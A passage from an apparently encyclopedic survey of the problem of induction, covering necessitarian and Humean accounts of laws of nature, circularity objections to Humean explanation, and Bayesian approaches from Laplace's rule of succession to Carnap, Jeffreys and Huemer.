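This gives Castro some advantage with people who already judge hypotheses by how well they explain. Castro has since replied to Psillos's criticisms and still defends the timeless connection.

### Foster's puzzle and the value of prediction

In *The Divine Lawmaker* (2004), Foster argued that a law limited to one period would be "inherently more puzzling" than a universal one. He thought that, unless we suppose a malicious demon is at work, we could never explain why one moment should be so important in the structure of the universe, so an explanation that relied on such a law would always be unsatisfactory.

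Beebee points out that the so-far hypothesis does not commit us to any special moment, since there might be one, many or none. She also thinks we could equally ask why a law should treat all times alike. A change in the laws strikes us as strange because we expect things to go on as before, and the inductive sceptic denies we have any right to expect this. Foster said that a time-limited law would not satisfy "our rational concerns", but Beebee takes these to be the concerns of people who have stopped worrying about induction.

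Another possible reply is that the timeless hypothesis predicts what future Fs will be like, while the so-far hypothesis does not. Scientists usually prefer theories that make new predictions. Beebee doubts that this preference carries over to metaphysics, where we do not expect theories to have testable consequences. Her doubt is questionable here, because Armstrong wants to infer particular laws, including laws that physicists test.

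Her other objection is stronger. The sceptic thinks we have no reason to believe any hypothesis that makes predictions about the unobserved, so if we count predictive power in favour of a hypothesis, we assume that the sceptic is wrong. Non-sceptics can doubt this reply too. A hypothesis that predicts more is more useful if true, and easier to test, but it can also go wrong in more ways. Its predictions support it when they come true, but everything the timeless hypothesis has predicted about observed Fs also follows from the so-far hypothesis.

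### The inference problem

Armstrong's deduction from the law to its instances raises a different difficulty, which van Fraassen called the inference problem. N(F, G) is a statement about two universals, and van Fraassen asked why it should entail "all Fs are Gs", which is about the particular things that have those universals.

He used an analogy with parents and children, which Hildebrand (2011) discusses in *Empiricism, Natural Regularity, and Necessity*. If X knows Y, it doesn't follow that X's children are Y's children. It does follow if X has the same children as Y, but that nearly repeats the conclusion. Armstrong faces a similar choice. If N(F, G) only means that all Fs are Gs, it entails the regularity but, by his own argument, can't explain it. If it means something more, he has to say why the regularity follows. In Psillos's example, red is warmer than blue, but this relation between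 the colours doesn't make red things blue.

Alexander Bird, whose argument Hildebrand also describes, thinks that a further law can't connect N(F, G) with the regularity, because we would then need another law to connect that law with what it governs, and so on without end. He thinks that logic can't connect them either. Suppose that whenever a relation P holds between F and G, each F has a certain probability of being G. "P(F, G)" has the same logical form as "N(F, G)", but it does not entail that all Fs are Gs. So if "N(F, G)" does entail this, the entailment does not come from its logical form.

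Hildebrand concludes that the connection between a law and its regularity must be a basic necessity that we cannot analyse further. Jonathan Schaffer considers this legitimate, because anyone who introduces a basic notion may lay down axioms about what it does. Hildebrand's definition of necessitation serves as such an axiom. It also answers Lewis's complaint about Armstrong's suggestive name, since we infer what follows from a law using the axiom rather than the name.

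The solution requires us to accept a necessity that nobody can explain. Armstrong may also have to change his view that fundamental properties have no powers or necessary connections built into them, because N is itself a universal and the axiom gives it a necessary connection with regularities. Hildebrand suggests that Armstrong's followers could make an exception for N.

The axiom also makes the law harder to infer. If necessitation guarantees that all Fs are Gs at every time, we can easily deduce what the next F will be like, but we have to infer a permanent guarantee from the Fs observed so far. If it guarantees only that the Fs up to now are Gs, our observations support it better, but we can deduce nothing about the next F. Oaken laws have a similar problem, because even if we know such a law, we can't deduce what the next F will be like unless we also know that nothing will interfere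 with it.

### Persuading a sceptic and stating a coherent view

Armstrong's argument will not persuade an inductive sceptic. Someone who rejects every ampliative inference will also reject inference to the best explanation (IBE). A sceptic who accepts IBE for what has already happened can accept the so-far hypothesis and make no predictions. Ellis himself writes that a solution must "ultimately be epistemological", because it has to vindicate our inductive practices. A claim about what the world is like can vindicate them only if we have reason to believe it.

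As Psillos argues, we can't learn by induction that the observed As share an essence that includes being B, if that knowledge is what justifies induction. Howard Sankey tries to avoid this circularity by arguing that the existence of natural kinds is the best explanation of the success of science. Psillos replies that things could fall into natural kinds without having essential dispositions, and that Sankey's argument relies on inference to the best explanation in any case.

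The argument is much stronger as part of a coherent view. Someone can consistently accept IBE, think that timeless connections explain our observations better than connections that lapse, and take it as an axiom that necessary connections guarantee regularities. She then has a reason to expect bodies to go on gravitating. But believing in necessary connections does not by itself commit her to thinking that they are timeless. She has to add that claim, and her reason will probably be that timeless connections are simpler or less arbitrary.

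Her view may also cover fewer inductions than it seems to. Backmann (2022), in *Necessarily the old riddle necessary connections and the problem of induction*, argues that most everyday inductions do not involve necessary connections between fundamental physical properties or essences. Someone who expects the other pears on a tree to be ripe relies partly on facts about that tree and the weather, which fundamental laws alone do not fix. Learning these facts also requires induction.

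A coherent view may also not need necessary connections at all. Psillos thinks induction can be reliable as long as properties do in fact occur together, whether or not anything forces them to. Beebee accuses defenders of necessity of a double standard. If they may rely on their belief that the connections are timeless, Humeans may rely on their belief that nature is regular at all times. Both beliefs imply that the future will be regular, and neither side seems to have non-inductive grounds for its belief.

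Defenders of necessity will answer that they can explain why nature is regular and Humeans cannot. Beebee thinks this has nothing to do with our grounds for induction. Bhogal accepts, for the sake of argument, that she is right about persuading the sceptic. But if he is right that we should extend a pattern to new cases only when something would explain it, then whether we can explain nature's regularity does bear on our grounds for induction.

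## Induction when laws are only patterns of events

Humeans think that laws are patterns in events. It is not obvious how a pattern could explain the events that make it up, or what could explain the largest patterns. Bhogal argues that we should extend a pattern only when something would explain it. If that is right, these questions matter for induction as well as for the theory of laws.

### How the best system works

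Loewer (2019), in *Humean Laws and Explanation*, traces the modern idea of a law to the seventeenth century, when Descartes, Newton and others thought of laws as mathematical principles describing how God governs matter. On this view, laws govern events and form a simple and comprehensive system. Non-Humeans have mostly dropped God from the account but still hold that laws govern events. Humeans think we should drop that idea too and keep only the idea that laws form such a system.

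In Lewis's version, the mosaic consists of fundamental properties at points of space and time, together with the distances between those points, and the laws belong to the true system that best balances simplicity and informativeness. In a universe that obeys Newton's laws, a table of every planet's position at every moment would be very informative but enormously long. We could derive the whole table from a few lines giving Newton's laws and the masses, positions and velocities at one moment. How well any system can balance the two depends, as Lewis put it, on "how kind nature is". If events were disordered enough, every informative system would be about as long as a list of the events, and there might be no laws.

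Laws can also involve probabilities. Suppose that a million radioactive atoms decay at different times, in no particular order. Listing the times would add a million axioms, while stating a half-life adds only one and lets us estimate how many atoms will be left at any time. Loewer says that probabilistic laws belong in the best system because they add a lot of information and make it only slightly less simple.

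Lewis then used laws to define causation and what would have happened in other circumstances. Heating a balloon caused it to burst if it would not have burst without the heating. It would not have burst if it stays intact in the possible worlds most like ours where nobody heats it, and a world is more like ours if it obeys our laws. So Humeans can talk about causes and about what would have happened, while holding that everything depends on the mosaic. They also point out that physicists value simplicity and informativeness when they judge proposed fundamental theories.

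The best system summarises the whole mosaic, so what the laws are today depends partly on future events. The best summary of events so far may therefore get the laws wrong.

### Explaining an event by fitting it into a pattern

Humeans can accept most of what scientists say when they explain things. For example, they can agree that Newton's laws explain Kepler's, because Kepler's can be derived from them, and that general relativity and a collision of black holes explain why detectors registered gravitational waves in 2015. But Humeans have more trouble saying why these derivations count as explanations, because they can't say, as non-Humeans can, that the laws made the events happen.

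Bhogal, in *Humeanism about Laws of Nature*, thinks that laws which are only patterns explain events by unifying them. When one billiard ball hits another and the second moves off, the laws of mechanics explain its motion by showing that it belongs to a pattern that includes a huge number of other events. Friedman and Kitcher developed this idea as an account of explanation in general, though Bhogal admits that philosophers have never worked it out in enough detail. Duguid (2021) defends a similar view under the name "pattern subsumption".

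### The charge of circularity

Tim Maudlin and others object that Humean explanations are circular. Suppose it is a law that sodium salts burn with a yellow flame. The law is meant to help explain why a particular flame was yellow. But on the Humean view, it is a law because of what happens in the mosaic, including that flame's being yellow.

In 2012 Loewer replied by distinguishing two kinds of explanation. We explain a fact metaphysically by stating what it consists in, as when we explain the temperature of a gas by the average kinetic energy of its molecules. We usually explain an event scientifically by citing earlier events and laws, as when we say that a balloon burst because someone heated the air in it. Loewer sees no circle because the mosaic explains the laws metaphysically, while the laws explain parts of the mosaic scientifically.

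Lange (2012), in *Grounding, scientific explanation, and Humean laws*, answered that the two kinds of explanation can be chained. An object tips over because its centre of mass is not above its base. The position of the centre of mass consists in the positions and masses of the object's parts, so these help to explain, scientifically, why the object tips over. Lange's general principle is that if one fact helps to explain another scientifically, then whatever the first fact consists in also helps to explain the second scientifically. The principle implies that the flame's being yellow helps to explain itself.

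Michael Hicks and Peter van Elswyk offered a counterexample to the principle. A lion's presence explains why there are few prey animals nearby, and the lion's position consists partly in the position of an electron in its body, yet the electron's position doesn't seem to explain the shortage of prey. In *Transitivity, self-explanation, and the explanatory circularity argument against Humean accounts of natural law*, Lange (2016) restricts the principle by adding contrasts. The lion's being there *rather than elsewhere* explains why there are few prey animals rather than many. But the electron's being there rather than elsewhere does not explain why the lion is there rather than elsewhere, because the lion would have been there anyway. The restricted principle still counts against the Humean, because a single sodium salt burning blue would have prevented "all sodium salts burn yellow" from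 being a law.

Loewer thinks the principle is plausible only for causal explanations, because whatever makes up a cause helps produce the effect, but Humean laws don't cause anything. Bhogal and Duguid add that if explaining an event means fitting it into a simple pattern, we lose the explanation when we replace the pattern with a long list of the events that make it up, because the list doesn't unify them.

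Lange (2023), in *A new circularity in explanations by Humean laws of nature*, constructs another circle to avoid this reply, using only metaphysical explanations:

- The flame's being yellow helps to make it a law that sodium salts burn yellow.
- Its being a law is what gives this generalisation the power to explain the flame's being yellow.
- So the flame's being yellow helps to give the generalisation its power to explain that very fact.

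Lange thinks this is nearly as bad as a fact explaining itself. He says Humeans can call it harmless only if they weaken the notion of scientific explanation so much that we might no longer recognise it as explanation.

A Humean who holds the unification view can probably accept the circularity. There is nothing wrong with a jigsaw piece helping to make up the picture that shows where the piece belongs. But the comparison also supports Lange's complaint, because seeing where a piece belongs does not tell us why it fits with the others. Asking why nature has any patterns at all is more like asking why the pieces fit together.

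### An argument that fails

Bhogal uses these ideas about explanation to ask whether Humeans can trust induction. He leaves the sceptic aside and looks for a coherent view, attractive to Humeans themselves, on which scientists' inductions are justified. His first argument that there is no such view is short:

- If we think that nothing explains an observed pattern, we should not expect it to continue.
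- On the Humean view, nothing explains the patterns we have observed.
- So Humeans should not expect those patterns to continue.

The first premise needs the exception for special information, but Humeans have no oracle to consult. They will reject the second premise, and Bhogal agrees that they should. It sounds right because Humeans believe that nothing behind the mosaic makes it the way it is, but something may still explain the *parts* of the mosaic. On the unification view, larger patterns explain smaller ones, so a Humean can say that the thousand samples of gold melted at 1,064 °C because of a pattern in how gold atoms behave everywhere.

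### The argument about the most general regularities

The larger pattern may have an explanation too, if it fits into one that is larger still. But this has to stop somewhere, and Bhogal's improved argument concerns the place where it stops:

- If we think that nothing would explain an extended pattern even if it held, we should not expect the observed pattern to extend that far, unless we have special information that it will.
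- Humeans think that nothing would explain the most general regularities of the world, whatever those turn out to be.
- Humeans have no special information that the patterns they have observed will extend that far.
- So Humeans should not expect the observed patterns to extend to the most general regularities.

The conservation of energy may be one of these regularities. Physicists infer that energy is conserved in all interactions because they have found it conserved in those they have observed. If no wider pattern includes this one, a Humean cannot explain it, and by Bhogal's argument she should not draw the inference.

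Many everyday inductions are still reasonable if laws are only patterns of events. Suppose there will be 10,000 ravens in all of history, all of them black. Someone who has seen 20 black ravens expects the next five to be black too. A Humean can explain the resulting pattern of 25 black ravens by fitting it into the pattern that covers all 10,000. Bhogal thinks a Humean would give up too much by settling for inductions like this one, because inferences about the whole universe, even if people rarely need them, are how we form beliefs about the basic structure of the world.

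It is unclear whether the argument can stop where Bhogal wants it to. Imagine a universe with exactly 10,000 interactions, where energy is conserved in all of them. A Humean could explain the pattern in any 9,999 of them by fitting it into the pattern in all 10,000, but she could not explain the pattern in all 10,000. So the argument would block the inference that energy is conserved in all 10,000 interactions, but not the inference that it is conserved in all but one. Bhogal might reply that a universal generalisation does more than add one instance, since it also implies that there are no exceptions anywhere. Even so, it is strange for one more interaction to make so much difference to what she can infer.

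One way to remove the strangeness is to say that fitting a pattern into a slightly larger one is too weak an explanation to support a prediction. Humeans may then also be unable to justify predicting that the next five ravens will be black, unless there is a better explanation of why those ravens are black. The other way is to deny that induction depends on explanation as the first premise claims.

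### Could anything explain the most general regularities?

The premise that Humeans can't explain the most general regularities is hard to dispute. They can explain some broad regularities by deriving them from lower-level ones. For example, physical chemists can use regularities in physics to derive that every reaction of magnesium with oxygen gives off heat. But there are no lower-level regularities from which to derive those of fundamental physics.

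In his survey, Bhogal finds it unsatisfying for a Humean to say that the laws themselves explain why the world is regular, even leaving circularity aside. On the Humean view, calling F = ma a law means that it belongs to the best summary of the mosaic, which does not help us understand why the mosaic has such a neat summary. Linford (2025), in *Without microphysical causation, just anything cannot begin to exist just anywhere*, defends the related view that there is no causation in fundamental physics by arguing that we can explain the world's order without causes. But if those explanations rely on laws, a Humean who uses them still has to say what explains the most basic regularities.

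### Do we already know that the world is orderly?

Galen Strawson thinks it absurd to say that nothing makes the world regular. He argues that if Humeans are right, the order we see is a fluke, like a film appearing by chance on a random screen. In reply, Beebee proposed something that could serve as the special information Bhogal says Humeans lack.

In *Does Anything Hold the Universe Together?*, Beebee (2006) agrees that the world's order is, in a sense, what Strawson calls an "outrageous run of luck", but she points out that we accept other runs of luck. Each of us exists only because an enormous number of chance events brought our ancestors together, and few of us think there must be a hidden reason for that. She also doubts that Strawson's alternative explains anything. He thinks that something holds the universe together but that we can have no positive idea of what it is. Beebee compares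 this to saying that two people who happened to meet on a train were destined to meet, which sounds like an explanation but only says that their meeting was somehow no accident.

As for prediction, Beebee thinks the screen and the world differ in what we know about them. We know that the pixels are random, so we can't predict a sensible next frame. But we take ourselves to know, fallibly, that the universe is very orderly, so it is no surprise when it stays orderly. We could not act without some such belief.

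Bhogal replies that we should give up this belief if we discover that the order is a fluke. Most of us believe that pictures on computer screens are orderly, and we would at first believe this of Strawson's screen too, but we would stop once we learned how that screen worked. He argues that someone who thinks the world's regularities are lucky accidents has likewise lost her reason to think the world is orderly in general.

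Beebee's comparison with our own existence does not help with this, because we already know that we exist, whereas the belief that the universe is orderly is partly about the future. Saying that we would be dead without this belief does not justify it either, since a sceptic can agree that it has been useful.

But Beebee may have conceded more to Strawson than she needed to. When we learn that a screen is random, we learn that each pixel takes its colour by chance, whatever came before. Humeanism does not imply that events happen this way. As Loewer points out, a long run of heads is a coincidence if the tosses are fair, because each result came about by chance. But the axioms of the best system describe the world at its most basic level, and no chance process produced their instances. So for Humeans the most general regularities are unexplained, but they are not flukes in the way that the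 film is.

### When a pattern needs no explanation

As a Humean, Bhogal hopes to reject part of the premise that links induction to explanation. He thinks the link holds in most cases but hopes to show that the most general regularities are exceptions. In his survey he suggests that if explaining something means fitting it into a larger pattern, the largest patterns can't be explained, so perhaps their lack of an explanation is not a defect. He admits that a proper defence would need a general account of which facts require explanation.

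Someone could accept Bhogal's verdicts on the gene and the screen, the examples behind the premise, without agreeing that energy conservation should be treated in the same way. We call the match between the gene and anaemia a coincidence because of what we already know about both, and we know how the screen works. In both examples, we use our knowledge of how the wider world works to conclude that the pattern is unlikely to extend. We can't do this when the pattern covers everything, because there is no wider world to draw on.

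This would remove an objection to the inference about energy, but it would not give Humeans a reason to draw it. They would still have to start with some confidence that the mosaic is orderly. Loewer says that there is nothing irrational in thinking orderly mosaics more probable than disorderly ones, or in thinking them all equally probable, so on his view Humeans may expect order but don't have to.

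### Is it any easier for non-Humeans?

Many Humeans respond to worries about induction by saying, as Beebee does, that non-Humeans can't answer the sceptic either. Bhogal accepts this but thinks it misses his point, because a non-Humean can consistently prefer explanations that use simple, unchanging laws, and nothing else in her view counts against such explanations. It would be a problem for her if physicists often took changing laws seriously, but they rarely do. Paul Dirac considered in 1937 whether the fundamental constants change over time, but Bhogal regards such suggestions as unusual.

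In the blog post *Do laws explain regularities?*, Schwarz asks why non-Humeans may assume that the laws are simple if Humeans may not assume that the regularities are simple. Bhogal would answer that only the Humeans' assumption conflicts with something they already accept, namely that we should not expect patterns to extend when nothing would explain them.

That answer depends on non-Humean laws explaining regularities, which Schwarz doubts. Physics textbooks usually don't explain why opposite charges attract, and they certainly don't explain it by saying it is a law. If anything, he thinks, calling it a law tells us there is no deeper explanation. Loewer has similar doubts, because laws do not literally cause events, and declaring that a basic law guarantees a regularity doesn't seem to explain why the regularity holds.

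If they are right, Bhogal's argument also applies to non-Humeans, who would have no explanation of the most general regularities either. Nobody could then justifiably infer that energy is always conserved. Most philosophers would take that as a reason to reject the link between induction and explanation, at least for the most general regularities, rather than to give up physics.

### What experiments can teach a Humean

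Dewar and Weatherall (2026) argue in *A Treatise of Humean Nature* that Humeans can't make sense of experiments. Experimenters often create situations that have never existed before, and draw conclusions about what happens in such situations anywhere. In Copenhagen in 1820, Hans Christian Ørsted placed a compass needle parallel to a wire and found that it turned when a current flowed. By his own account, earlier experimenters had placed the needle at right angles to the wire and seen no effect. Physicists concluded from his result that a needle placed parallel to a current would turn anywhere.

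Dewar and Weatherall argue that Humeans have difficulty justifying induction because the best system for one region need not resemble the best system for the whole mosaic. Scientists have directly observed only a small region, so a Humean has no reason to think that their best summary of it applies elsewhere. She could not assume, as astronomers do, that hydrogen burns in distant stars as it does in the sun. Nor could she assume, as palaeontologists do, that the limits on how efficiently blood can be pumped were the same for extinct animals as for living ones.

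Dewar and Weatherall argue that this goes beyond the usual problem of induction. Everyone has to admit that the future might not resemble the past, but Humeans also deny that anything in the world makes it do so. Dewar and Weatherall call this denial an "inductive defeater", meaning a belief that takes away the force of inductive evidence. They compare it to knowing that a coin's tosses are independent, which would stop us inferring from 100 heads in a row that the coin always lands heads.

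The comparison with the coin is questionable. Tosses are independent in the relevant sense when the result of one makes no difference to the probability of the next. Humeans make a different claim, that events do not *necessitate* one another. Under Sober's condition, evidence about observed cases bears on unobserved ones if we think the two are correlated. A Humean can think that distant stars are probably like the sun without thinking that anything forces them to be.

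Dewar and Weatherall can ask what entitles the Humean to think so. Their own answer is that scientists have found the same regularities in every region they could examine, and that we can defensibly, though not infallibly, infer that these regularities hold everywhere. But the Humean seems able to make the same inference about actual events from the same observations. To block her inference, Dewar and Weatherall need something like Bhogal's premise that we should not extend a pattern if nothing would explain it.

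They also argue from what would have happened if things had gone differently. Imagine a world with three kinds of particle: rock, paper and scissor. Paper has often met rock and destroyed it, and scissor has often met paper and destroyed it, but rock and scissor have never met. A physicist called Lucy plans to bring them together. If she forgets to go to work that day and nobody else ever tries, there may be no Humean law about rock and scissor, and so no law that she failed to discover. If the other encounters are enough to determine a law about rock and scissor, it is unclear why anyone should pay for her experiment. And if she carries it out, she seems to help make the law she wanted to discover.

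Humeans have a reasonable reply to some of this. If Lucy is going to do the experiment, its result is already part of the mosaic. She does not know which mosaic she lives in, and the experiment will give her evidence. She helps to make the law only in the way that every yellow flame helps to make the law about sodium. But if rock destroys scissor, Lucy will think that this would have been a law even if the two had never met. That is harder for Humeans to account for, because on their view it may well be false. This is a serious problem for a theory of laws, but it does not show that Lucy is wrong to expect the same result next time.

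Smithson, in *Non-Humean Laws and Scientific Practice*, uses scientific practice to argue for the opposite conclusion. He imagines an all-knowing oracle who tells scientists that nothing governs the mosaic. Smithson thinks they would soon go back to making predictions and testing laws as before. They don't think about what lies behind the mosaic when they are in the laboratory, and human beings probably can't stop making inductions. The scientists would also have no need to stop, because their predictions would keep succeeding.

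The first two reasons concern what scientists would do, and people can carry on with a practice after losing their justification for it. The third would be a good reason if the scientists knew it. But Smithson's oracle tells them only that nothing governs events, not that events will stay orderly. They would have to rely on induction to know that their predictions would keep succeeding.

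## The probability of a universal law on finite evidence

Humeans and non-Humeans both need to say how confident we can be in a law after a finite number of observations. Pierre-Simon Laplace's 1774 answer makes another success almost certain after a long run of successes, but still gives a law without exceptions a probability of zero. Later writers have either accepted this result or changed Laplace's assumptions to avoid it.

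### The rule of succession

Suppose every sample of gold has the same chance, θ, of melting at 1,064 °C, whatever happens to the other samples, and that we don't know θ. Laplace started from a uniform prior, which treats all values of θ from 0 to 1 alike. The probability that θ lies between 0.3 and 0.4, for example, is 0.1, the same as the probability that it lies between 0.9 and 1.

If we knew θ, the probability of n successes in a row would be θⁿ. Since we don't, we average θⁿ over all the possible values:

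P(n successes in a row) = ∫₀¹ θⁿ dθ = 1/(n + 1)

In the same way, the probability of n + 1 successes in a row is 1/(n + 2). Dividing this by 1/(n + 1) gives the rule of succession:

P(next succeeds | n successes) = (n + 1)/(n + 2)

Laplace applied the rule to the sunrise. According to *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), he took the Earth to be 5,000 years old, which made 1,826,213 sunrises, so the probability of another was 1,826,214/1,826,215. He added that someone who understood what regulates the days and seasons should be far more confident.

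A similar division gives the probability that the next m samples will *all* succeed, which is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After 1,000 successes the results are:

| Further samples | Probability that all succeed |
|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.999 |
| 1,000 | 0.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 |
| No limit | 0 |

A uniform prior over the infinitely many values of θ gives the exact value 1 a probability of zero. Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior, so the probability stays at zero. Assuming that the universe contains a finite amount of gold hardly helps. If a trillion samples remain to be melted, the probability that they all fit the law is about one in a billion.

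Augustus De Morgan, who promoted Laplace's work in England, called this result "at variance with all our notions". Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau explain in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2023) that he still thought the calculation was correct for someone who knows nothing except the run of successes. The rest of us already believe, from wide experience, that nature follows uniform laws, so a single instance of something new can persuade us as much as many instances would persuade someone without that belief. De Morgan therefore treated Laplace's figures as minimums. Hume would ask how the earlier experience justified the belief in uniform laws.

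### Carnap's retreat to the next instance

From 1942 until his death in 1970, Rudolf Carnap tried to construct an inductive logic, a system of rules for how strongly any given evidence supports any given hypothesis. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates his favourite version with three individuals that may or may not have some property. If these are three samples of gold, there are eight possible sequences of success and failure. Carnap did not give each sequence the same probability, which would have made the past irrelevant, as in Barnett and Li's strings of 0s and 1s. He gave the same probability to each possible *number* of successes, and divided it equally among the sequences with that number:

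| Successes | Sequences | Probability of each sequence |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 3 | 1/12 |
| 1 | 3 | 1/12 |
| 0 | 1 | 1/4 |

The first two samples both succeed in the sequence with three successes, which has probability 1/4, and in one of the sequences with two, which has probability 1/12. The probability that both succeed is therefore 1/4 + 1/12, or 1/3. Given two successes, the probability that the third sample also succeeds is 1/4 divided by 1/3, or 3/4, as the rule of succession implies.

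With N samples, the probability that they all succeed is 1/(N + 1). Carnap defined the probability of an unlimited generalisation as the limit of this value as N goes to infinity, which is zero. He later described a range of systems in which evidence outweighs the starting probabilities more quickly or more slowly, but generalisations about an infinite domain have zero probability in those too.

Carnap accepted this and proposed a different measure of how well evidence supports a law. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*, he explained the confirmation of a law as the confirmation of its next, unobserved instance. Carnap's *On Inductive Logic* (1945) also defines a "qualified" version, which for "all swans are white" is the probability that a new swan will be white. The unqualified version is the probability that a new thing will be white if it is a swan,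 a condition that a shoe meets because it is not a swan. Carnap thought philosophers had overestimated the importance of universal statements in science. A jeweller, for instance, needs to know how the gold in front of her will behave, but doesn't need a view about all the gold in the universe.

This may be enough for the jeweller, but it does not give anyone a reason to believe a law. A generalisation can score highly on Carnap's measure even when we already know it is false. Suppose one of a million samples has failed to melt at 1,064 °C. The probability that the next one melts at that temperature is then 1,000,000/1,000,002, or 0.999998. For a generalisation with 1,000 successes and no exceptions, the probability is only 0.999. The refuted generalisation scores higher, so a high score can't justify believing that a law holds.

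### Giving the law a positive prior

Harold Jeffreys wrote that the low confidence implied by Laplace's rule "does not correspond to my state of belief or anybody else's". In 1921 he and Dorothy Wrinch, drawing on work by C. D. Broad, had proposed that simple laws should have positive probabilities before we make any observations. (Karl Popper later objected that a simple theory is often a special case of a more complicated one, and so can't be more probable.)

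Suppose we give the exact law a prior of 0.01 and spread the other 0.99 uniformly over the values of θ. If the law is true, n successes in a row are certain. If it is false, their probability is 1/(n + 1), as before. Bayes' theorem then gives:

P(law | n successes) = 0.01 / [0.01 + 0.99/(n + 1)] = (n + 1)/(n + 100)

| Successes | Probability of the law |
|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.505 |
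| 1,000 | 0.91 |
| 10,000 | 0.99 |

After 1,000 successes, the probability that the next million samples all succeed is also at least 0.91, compared with 0.001 under Laplace's prior. Even with a much lower prior of one in a million, the law would reach a probability of one half after about a million successes.

The biologist J. B. S. Haldane published a rule of this kind in 1932. Wagenmakers and colleagues explain it using a prior probability of one half for the law, which makes the law's probability after n successes (n + 1)/(n + 2). Laplace had assigned this value only to the probability that the next case is a success. Under Haldane's rule, the probability that the next case is an exception is 1/(n + 2)². After 1,000 successes, this is about one in a million, compared with about one in a thousand under Laplace's rule.

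These results also depend on what we expect if the law is false. A uniform prior makes a long run of successes very unlikely without a law, so the run strongly supports the law. Wagenmakers and colleagues also consider priors that favour high values of θ. Under one of these, θ averages about 0.99 if the law is false, and 1,000 successes are then only 11 times as probable with the law as without it. They raise the probability of a law from 0.01 to 0.10, rather than to 0.91 as under the uniform prior. Someone who thinks gold might *nearly* always melt at 1,064 °C therefore needs far more evidence before believing that it always does.

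Jeffreys's approach also bears on the difference between laws and accidents. *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* (2008) reports that he distinguished populations whose members are all alike because of a general rule from populations with no general rule, where "all" is just one possible number among others. Suppose there are exactly a million samples of gold and a general rule has a prior probability of 0.01. If there is no rule, every number of successes from none to a million is equally probable, so the prior probability that all the samples succeed by accident is about one in a million. The rule therefore starts out about 10,000 times as probable as the accident.

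On this calculation, such an accident would be an extraordinary coincidence, as believers in laws hold. But, as before, melting samples does not change the ratio, which comes from the prior for the rule and from the assumption that, without a rule, all the numbers are equally probable.

Jaakko Hintikka found a way to give generalisations positive probabilities within a system like Carnap's. Suppose we draw 20 balls from an urn and ten are red. In Carnap's systems, the probability that the next ball is red depends only on how many balls were drawn and how many were red, not on whether the other ten were all blue or came in several colours. Hintikka, and later Ilkka Niiniluoto and Theo Kuipers, let the probability also depend on the number of colours seen so far. As long as every ball drawn has been red, "all the balls are red" can then have a positive probability that grows. One blue ball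 refutes it, but "all the balls are red or blue" can still have a positive probability.

Hintikka's systems show that Carnap could have kept most of his inductive logic without giving laws a probability of zero. The systems don't determine how probable laws should be before any evidence, so we have to choose that probability, as Wrinch and Jeffreys did.

### A rival that fits the same data

The worked example compared the exact law only with the hypothesis that θ might have any value, but the law also has competitors like the grue hypothesis, which fit every observation so far. One is "all gold melts at 1,064 °C until next year, and at 900 °C after that". If we give this hypothesis the same prior as the law, 0.01, and spread the remaining 0.98 uniformly, the two hypotheses each have a probability of about 0.48 after 1,000 successes. The law's probability will stay below one half however many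 samples we melt this year.

Popper thought this was a devastating objection to using probability to justify induction. Martin, Prim and colleagues (2026), in *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens*, adapt one of his examples. They compare the hypothesis that all swans are white with the hypothesis that swans are white in Raleigh, North Carolina, and black everywhere else. If we only look at swans in Raleigh, the hypothesis with the higher prior will remain more probable no matter how many we see.

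We could refute one of the swan hypotheses by going somewhere else, but we can't observe this year how gold will melt next year. Popper also cited the theories of Newton and Einstein, which he said were equally compatible with the evidence available in 1917. That example is doubtful, because Einstein had already used general relativity in 1915 to account for the anomaly in Mercury's orbit. But his point applies to temporary laws about gold, and as with the emeralds, any preference for the permanent law must already be in the priors.

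### Equal probabilities for what?

The Principle of Indifference says that we should give alternatives equal probabilities if we have no reason to prefer one of them. It would be a natural way to choose priors if its results didn't depend on how we describe the alternatives. In *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic*, Michael Huemer gives the example of Sue, who has driven 100 miles in between one and two hours. If we treat all the possible times as equally likely, the probability that she took less than an hour and a half is 1/2. But taking less than an hour and a half means averaging more than 66.7 miles per hour, and her average speed must have been between 50 and 100. If we treat all the possible speeds as equally likely, the probability is 2/3.

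Inductive predictions also depend on which possibilities we treat as equally probable. Suppose a process produces either A or B each time. If we give equal probability to every *sequence* of results, which corresponds to treating all possible worlds as equally probable, the probability that the next result is A is 1/2, even after a million As in a row. If we instead give equal probability to every value of the *chance* of A, we get the rule of succession, and the probability of another A after 98 in a row is 0.99.

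Huemer proposes that we apply the principle to whatever is most basic in the order of explanation. Suppose someone draws a marble from a bag that contains only red, blue or green marbles, and makes sure that a lamp is on if the marble is red and off otherwise. The colour of the marble explains the state of the lamp, so we should give the three colours equal probabilities. The probability that the lamp is on is then 1/3, rather than the 1/2 we would get by treating on and off as equally probable. Likewise, Sue's speed explains how long she took, so Huemer favours 2/3. The chance of A also explains the sequence of results, so we should be indifferent between chances rather than sequences.

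The argument works only if chances explain results. Huemer thinks they do if laws govern events. For a Humean, events are more basic than laws, which summarise them, so under Huemer's version of the Principle of Indifference she must treat all sequences of events as equally probable and cannot learn from experience. Huemer takes this as a reason to reject Humeanism. But a Humean who does not accept the Principle of Indifference can start with more confidence in orderly sequences, and Loewer thinks this is permissible.

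The principle also has trouble with exact laws. If a law that A always happens means only that the chance of A is 1, a uniform prior gives the law a probability of zero. Huemer replies that a strict law rules out all exceptions, whereas something with a chance of 1 can fail to happen. For example, an infinitely sharp dart has zero chance of hitting any particular point on a board, yet it hits one. He therefore assigns a prior probability of 1/4 to "A must happen", 1/4 to "A cannot happen" and 1/2 to the possibility that A is a matter of chance. After n As, the strict law has a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 3), which is 0.98 after 97 As.

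Huemer admits that this makes induction too easy. After a single A, the probability of another is already 5/6, which he calls "scarcely believable". He suggests lowering it by allowing that no law may govern the process, or that A may depend on further conditions that vary between occasions.

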